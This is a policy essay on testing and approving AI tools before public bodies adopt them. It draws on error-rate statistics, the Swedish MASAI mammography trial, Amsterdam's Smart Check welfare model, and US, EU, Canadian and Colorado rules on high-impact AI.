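That result covers claimants as a whole. To show the same for a group that makes up 5% of cases, an office that draws cases at random needs about 2,980 of them (149 ÷ 0.05). If its files record who belongs to the group, it can draw just 149 cases from that group instead.

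A test that allows no errors will also reject many good tools. One with a true error rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 cases without a mistake. The office can allow some errors if it tests more cases. For $k$ allowed errors, it needs the smallest $n$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,0.02^{i}\,0.98^{\,n-i} \le 0.05$$

Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army guide to reliability testing, gives the general method. For a 2% limit it produces these numbers:

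| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Random draw needed for a 5% group | Chance that a tool with a 1% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 2,980 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 4,720 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 6,260 | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 7,720 | 46% |
| 4 | 456 | 9,120 | 52% |

Under Collins's tables, a tool tested on 500 cases passes with up to four errors but fails with five, an error rate of only 1%. A tool with a 1% error rate would have roughly a 90% chance of passing if the test used about 1,300 cases and allowed up to 17 errors.

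The office also has to fix the number of attempts. A tool with an error rate of exactly 2% passes the 149-case test about one time in twenty. If the vendor can ask for a fresh sample after every failure, the tool has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

The doctors who provide the reference answers will also make some mistakes, and with a limit as low as 2%, a few could change the result. A second doctor should therefore review every claim on which the tool and the first doctor disagree.

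### Past cases and shadow testing

It is easiest to test an AI on past cases first, but live cases can differ from them in unexpected ways. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past scans from five screening services in Britain's National Health Service. The AI caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first radiologist to read each scan, with slightly more false alarms. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The live data differed enough from the past data that the AI needed a new threshold for flagging a scan.

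This second step was a shadow test, which hospitals often call a silent trial. The people deciding each case must not see the AI's score, or their decisions would no longer be an independent comparison.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a shadow test that revealed a problem that testing on old images had missed. The model predicted from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On old images it had an AUC of 0.90. In a shadow test at the hospital in 2020 its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and it classed every kidney as needing surgery. The patients were younger than before, but the main problem was the file format. The old images were JPEG files and many of the new ones were PNG files. After the researchers converted the new images, the AUC rose to 0.85.

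Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and ran a second shadow test on new patients, where it reached 0.91. They needed the second test because they had used the first set of patients to find and fix the fault. A benefits office could have a similar problem if it tested a tool on typed files and then gave it scanned ones.

### Limited release, decision and expiry

The office has to let the tool affect some real claims, because shadow testing can't show how caseworkers will respond to the tool's advice. Ideally, it would randomly assign new claims to caseworkers with or without the tool, then have doctors check the decisions without knowing which group they came from. About 330 claims in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 20% to 12%. The office could instead start with one team, but that team might do better just because it has better caseworkers.

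The stop rule matters most during this release. For example, the office could pause if the tool recommends refusing nine or more of the first 200 claimants who clearly can't work. A tool with a 2% error rate would trigger this rule by chance about 2% of the time, and one with a 6% error rate would trigger it about 85% of the time.

The final decision can be to adopt the tool for only some cases. The office might use it for awards and leave possible refusals to caseworkers. After adoption, doctors would keep checking a random sample of decisions, including ones that nobody appealed. This stage has the least research behind it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

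If approval lapses after a year, the tool's supporters have to show that it still works, whereas under permanent approval a worried caseworker has to persuade her managers to switch it off.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Researchers in Sweden have tested AI on a judgement task, reading mammograms, with a gate much like this one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results of the MASAI trial. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest.

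The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. The researchers had decided that the AI would pass only if the rate with it was at most 20% higher than without it, even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, just inside the limit of 1.20. If the upper end had been 1.21, the AI would have failed even though its group had a lower rate of interval cancers.

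The 12% fall in these cancers that news reports often mention was a difference between 93 and 82 cases, which could easily be chance. There is better evidence that radiologists with AI detected more cancers at screening, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, without more false alarms. They also had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The trial included a safety check partway through, which required at least 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a detection rate of 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 in the standard group. The minimum was low, since the AI group could have had a detection rate 40% below the standard group's and still met it.

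In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, praises the trial but notes that it covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. It also collected no data on ethnicity and did not examine whether the AI was worth its cost. When the interim results appeared in 2023, one expert quoted by the British Science Media Centre raised fears of overdiagnosis, finding cancers that would never have done harm. The final results ease that worry a little, because the AI group later had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89).

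Even in Sweden, not everyone waited. Many regions had already started to introduce AI when the final results came out, according to Lund University.

A benefits office would find such a trial harder to run because wrongly refused claimants may just give up, whereas most missed cancers eventually cause symptoms or appear at the next screening.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam cancelled an AI project after putting it through an adoption gate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model that predicted which welfare applications needed investigation. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found nothing wrong, and officials wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors. They expected to save €2.4 million a year. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15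 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age.

The city first tried the model on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, which later audited the model, found that the first version wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. The bias was reversed on another common measure, the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40% for Dutch applicants and 33% for non-Dutch ones. The city had decided to judge fairness by the first measure, because people who were wrongly flagged had to go through a needless investigation.

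Amsterdam also measured its human baseline, which few institutions do. Its caseworkers turned out to be biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applications with serious errors, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. They did the reverse for applications without serious errors. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) warns that overall accuracy and measures of equal treatment can hide side effects like this, and advises checking each group's error rates before and after reweighting.

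In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, according to the Pulitzer Center.

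The model had failed at its main purpose, so stopping it was reasonable. The evidence of bias was weaker. Lighthouse Reports found that women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but that difference could be due to chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of everyone, it would have wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance almost a fifth of the time. With a larger pilot and a numerical limit on bias, the city could have distinguished a real difference from chance. Accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the model.

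Some critics thought the city should never have piloted the model. A council that represents benefit recipients persuaded officials to drop some variables, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that the model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, called the project "fundamentally a bad idea" despite its safeguards. Elected politicians should decide at the first stage whether a city should profile people who apply for help, because error rates can't settle that question. But Amsterdam's city council learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin.

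### Features that counter social pressure

Publishing results, good and bad, makes blind imitation less likely. Amsterdam was unusually open and gave journalists several versions of its model. But its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, is much less helpful. It marks Smart Check as out of use, yet still lists as advantages that the model judges applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. An official in another city who read only this entry might want to copy the tool. Independent evaluations of the AI systems that public bodies use are also scarce, according to *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency.

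Evaluators whom the vendor doesn't pay help protect against procurement incentives. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government funded the mammography trial, so the researchers did not depend on the AI's maker for that money.

Concern for status is a reason not to let whoever announced a project make the final decision on it. In Amsterdam, the pilot's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, and Groot Wassink, who was not running the pilot, refused. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with "enormous bias". Fear of criticism therefore helped to end this project, but an institution shouldn't rely on politicians' fears leading to the right decision.

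### Objections to gates

Adoption gates can be slow and expensive. The Swedish trial took almost five years from the first participant to the final result, partly because researchers had to wait two years for interval cancers to appear. A benefits office that handles 500 claims a month could perhaps finish in six months, with two on past claims, two in shadow and two of limited release. The expense may be harder to accept than the delay. If doctors examine 2,000 claims for half an hour each, the office pays for 1,000 hours of their time. *AI as an intervention* recommends silent trials in medicine partly because randomised trials are expensive. By the same reasoning, a small office could skip the randomised stage when mistakes are easy to reverse.

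Developers also update models faster than trials can test them, and an upgrade can greatly improve one measure while barely changing another. The Swedish trial tested version 1.7 of its software, and version 2.1 is now available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compares the two on stored Norwegian scans. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the figure barely changed (44.5% and 45.0%).

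Repeating a five-year trial for every upgrade would be foolish. Hospitals can quickly test a new version on stored scans, run it alongside the current system without acting on its results, and reserve another randomised trial for a change in how radiologists work with the AI, such as letting it clear some scans alone. The same approach would suit a benefits office, although the office would still be using an older model for a few weeks while it tested a better one. That delay matters because AI is improving so quickly, which is a good reason to keep the tests short and repeatable.

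The objection that gates entrench poor human practice is the hardest to answer. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers its own analysis had found biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, told journalists that this was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times.

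A pass mark based on the human baseline avoids part of this problem, because the tool only has to beat the caseworkers. But if the tool fails, the people whom caseworkers wrongly refuse are no better off. The office should therefore decide in advance what it will do if the caseworkers perform badly, as well as what it will do if the tool does. If doctors find that caseworkers get 20% of claims wrong, the office could retrain the caseworkers, give them more time per file, and measure their error rate again within a year, whether or not it buys any software.

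## Adoption gates in law and how they hold under pressure

An office that sets its own adoption gate can drop it when the launch date gets close. A gate in law or binding policy should be harder to drop. The US federal gate is a useful test because agencies faced a deadline in April 2026, and journalists and inspectors then checked what they had done.

### Which federal systems count as high-impact

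The federal gate is part of M-25-21, the memorandum that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. It applies to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A system can qualify even if a person oversees every decision. Agencies must presume that a tool is high-impact if it falls into one of 15 categories, such as deciding who gets federal benefits, detecting fraud against government services, or assessing risk for bail, sentencing or asylum.

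An agency can decide that a tool in one of these categories is not high-impact. An official must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who may overrule it. In January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security listed 51 uses as high-impact and another 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). For most of the 46, the department reasoned that the tool only supports officials' decisions.

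One of them is ELITE, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants. The department can point out that officers review the addresses before acting, but a hurried officer could miss an error, and a team could go to the wrong home.

The gate would not apply to some of the systems that have done the most harm. M-25-21 covers federal executive agencies, so it doesn't apply to courts or to state bodies such as the Michigan agency that ran MiDAS. It also excludes software that follows only rules written by people. A federal agency that copied Robodebt's income averaging could therefore avoid the gate, even if it issued many false debts.

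### The seven minimum practices

High-impact AI must meet seven minimum practices, each of which leaves a good deal to the agency:

| Practice | What the agency must do | What it can decide for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Run tests that reflect expected real-world results | The pass mark and the number of cases |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, data, risks, costs and expected benefit | Whether to measure the benefit or only describe it |
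| Monitoring | Look for harm and changes in performance | Which results would stop the tool |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who use the tool | How well they must do |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable | How many errors reviewers must catch |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal | When an appeal is appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate | How to respond |

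A vendor's secrecy about its model doesn't excuse an agency from testing it. The agency can question the system and examine the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. The impact assessment must also compare the tool with the agency's existing process, which is a step towards a human baseline.

The lack of a pass mark is a serious weakness. An agency could test a tool on 50 files, find 12 mistakes and launch it anyway if the responsible official signed to accept the risk. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool must review the impact assessment first, but that reviewer can only record concerns for the official to read and cannot block the launch.

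Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. After that, they had to safely stop using any high-impact AI that did not comply.

There are two exemptions. A pilot of limited scale and duration can go ahead without the full set of practices if the chief AI officer certifies it. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. Each waiver needs a written risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year.

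### What agencies did at the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, describes very uneven results. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not comply. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and withdrew four others.

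NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that the monitoring plans and independent review were incomplete. The State Department retired one high-impact use and kept two for which it listed no appeal process.

The Department of Energy reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did the same with a records management system, and had not met all the requirements for its one remaining high-impact use.

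At least five departments neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory: Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services. Health and Human Services oversees Medicare's WISeR trial, and OMB presumes that AI used to allocate care under public insurance is high-impact.

Few agencies used waivers. The Department of Energy waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it had classed the tool as not high-impact. Reclassifying a tool as not high-impact is an easier way to avoid the required practices than a waiver, because it removes all seven at once and needs no yearly renewal.

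### Correction or escape

Some of the reclassifications may be corrections. Most people use Copilot for tasks such as drafting emails, and an agency that classifies every office assistant as high-impact will have less time to examine the dangerous tools. However, a manager could use the same assistant to shortlist job applicants, and its output might well then be a principal basis for a decision. We can't tell from the timing whether an agency was correcting a mistake or evading the rules, because a deadline prompts both careful and evasive agencies to review their lists.

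The reasons an agency gives are more informative. Homeland Security published its update in July, three months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the changes. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without explaining why, although M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a justification for such decisions. CBP also deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. The department did justify downgrading a visa database, which it described as an advanced search function.

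ICE moved a licence-plate reader back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard entries too, though these had all read "in-progress". The department had said the tool became operational in September 2025, so by July it had been in use for about ten months, which makes the change hard to see as a correction. But the department also upgraded an airport screening tool to high-impact, which it would have had little reason to do if it only wanted to avoid work.

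An outside panel could help to distinguish downgrades that correct a mistaken label from those that avoid the rules for high-impact tools. It would classify a sample of uses from a description of what staff do with them, without knowing the agency's labels. If the panel often classified an agency's downgraded tools as high-impact, the agency would need to explain why it had downgraded them.

### What inspectors found

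The Small Business Administration (SBA) was one of the agencies that identified no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general reported that the agency had no process for identifying them, according to Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. The SBA had a $300,000 contract with the data company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans, but its inventory did not include the pilot. The inspector general thought the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent.

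Fraud detection is on OMB's list, so the managers should at least have explained their decision in writing. The project might have qualified for an exemption as a pilot, but only with the chief AI officer's approval. The agency had already said in July that it was expanding its anti-fraud work with Palantir. It accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that an inspector general reviewed the records for five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax agency. Only one of the five had documents describing how staff had tested it. Officials said they had checked the data but had not made documenting the checks a priority. Five cases is a small sample, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody ran a test. But another team can't check an undocumented test or repeat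 it when the model changes.

The IRS also promised that by November 2026 it would complete impact assessments for the high-impact AI it was already using. That is seven months after the deadline for stopping any use without one. GAO counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were sensitive or still in research.

GAO was more positive about Homeland Security. In February 2026 it found that the department's January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This was an improvement on 2023, when GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agencies' inventories, including Homeland Security's.

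A complete inventory can still contain very little information about whether a tool works. Immigration officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people from their faces or fingerprints. In January, eight months after the app came into use, ICE had not finished its impact assessment or set up a fail-safe or an appeal process. A later version of the inventory says that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established" but gives no error rate. ICE says it does not test the matching models itself, because CBP runs them.

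This helps explain why GAO's finding is more favourable than that of *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026), which argues that the department and ICE have failed to meet even minimal standards of transparency. GAO checked whether the required information was there, while Levinson-Waldman and Stafford ask whether the public could use it to judge a system's risks.

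The IRS may have run tests without recording them, and Homeland Security recorded safeguards but published no results. Agencies could fix both problems by publishing each tool's error rate and the number of cases it is based on, but M-25-21 does not require this.

The clearest premature launch in these records, though a smaller one, came in January 2026, when ICE began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants' résumés while pre-launch testing was still under way. ICE had retired the tool by July.

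### The European Union's postponed rules

The EU's AI Act (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*) covers both companies and public bodies. Its list of high-risk uses includes marking pupils' work, helping judges interpret facts and law, and helping authorities decide who gets public benefits. The company that supplies such a system must manage its risks, document it and state how accurate it is. A public authority must assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it.

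The authority's assessment covers who the system could harm and how staff will oversee it. It does not have to show that the system makes fewer mistakes than the authority's staff. A school could therefore comply by relying on a supplier's accuracy figures for pupils in another country.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Most tools in schools, courts and benefits offices are stand-alone, so these institutions have 16 more months without the duties.

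FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, says the delay allows time to finish technical standards and guidelines and to set up national authorities. That is reasonable, because a school can't easily comply with a standard that nobody has written. But delay can also encourage early launches. The original version of *Article 111, EU AI Act*, gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so an authority that launched a system before the rules applied would have had years longer to comply.

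### Canada's scoring questionnaire

Canada has the most systematic way of classifying automated decision systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the results, before a system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department will reduce it. The score places the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. The department must update the assessment after any significant change to the system.

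The directive also covers tools that only assist officials, so a department can't avoid it by arguing that a tool is not the "principal basis" for a decision. Unlike M-25-21, it could also apply to a human-written rule such as income averaging.

Departments still answer the questions about their own systems, and good answers about mitigation can lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points can take 15% off its risk score. A system that scores 55% is at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction lowers its score to about 47%, which is Level II, where the decision may be fully automated. The deduction makes sense if the mitigation works, but the questionnaire mostly records what the department says it has done. Publishing the answers helps because outsiders can at least challenge implausible ones.

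### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, was signed on 14 May 2026 and covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists education and essential government services among the areas the new law covers.

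Colorado's old AI law would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent harm and to carry out yearly impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both duties but keeps rules on disclosure and record-keeping. The state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. People can correct wrong information about themselves and, in some cases, ask for a human to reconsider a refusal. They cannot sue, and many industries are exempt. The privacy group EPIC objects to both limits in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*.

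The new law is hardly an adoption gate without an assessment that a system must pass before launch. It mainly helps people who challenge a bad decision.

| Rules | Systems covered | Main requirement before launch | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal | Principal basis for a significant decision | Testing and an impact assessment | Deadline was 3 April 2026 |
| EU | Listed high-risk uses | Supplier's checks and a rights assessment by public authorities | From 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
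| Canada | Makes or supports an administrative decision | Published, scored assessment | Now |
| Colorado | Materially influences an important decision | No impact assessment | From 1 January 2027, unless delayed |

### Who can make an agency stop

M-25-21 requires agencies to stop using AI that does not comply, but it sets no penalty for carrying on. It also creates no rights for the public, so a traveller misidentified by an app can't use the memo to sue the agency. Homeland Security had some excuse for missing the deadline, because a partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days. But agencies had a year's notice, and the Biden administration had introduced similar practices in March 2024.

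The chief AI officer is the official who could enforce the deadline inside an agency, but the job also includes promoting AI. Under the IRS's policy, the same official advises the agency's leadership on AI, can overrule a decision that a tool is not high-impact, and can let a pilot proceed without some of the minimum practices. An official who has told the leadership that a project will succeed has a personal reason to call it a pilot when the tests are late, although someone who knows the tools well may also be a good judge of them.

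The inspectors general who found the problems at the IRS and SBA had no such stake in the projects. Inspectors general could be asked to review a random sample of classifications each year, but they can only recommend changes. A stronger gate would let an outside body suspend a tool. Fines are a poorer remedy for public bodies because taxpayers would pay them, and the EU lets each member state decide how far to fine its own authorities.

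### The case for light rules

If the federal government had strictly enforced its deadline, it could have switched off useful tools over missing paperwork. Suppose that 80 of an agency's 100 AI tools are better than the processes they replaced and 20 are worse, and that 40 of the 100 miss the deadline. If lateness is unrelated to quality, stopping those 40 removes 32 good tools and 8 bad ones. If all 20 bad tools are late, it removes 20 good tools and 20 bad ones. The federal inventories rarely include error rates, so there is no way to tell from them which case is closer to the truth.

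Strict rules can also weaken a gate by giving agencies more reason to avoid the high-impact label. If the label meant a year of tests, agencies might classify many more tools as "supportive". A strict law may also do less good than a modest one if it never takes effect. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, technology companies warned that Colorado's 2024 law would drive business out of the state. The state replaced the law before it took effect.

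These are good arguments for short forms, quick approvals for similar tools and few duties for low-risk uses, but much weaker ones against testing a tool that can deprive someone of a benefit or their liberty. A test on a few hundred past cases could be cheaper than an impact assessment that takes several offices months to complete, and it shows more about whether the tool works.

An agency that misses a testing deadline can also restrict the tool instead of switching it off or ignoring the deadline. A benefits office, for example, could let the tool approve claims but leave possible refusals to staff until the test was done. Most claimants would still get a quick answer, and the extra work for staff would give the director a reason to finish the test.
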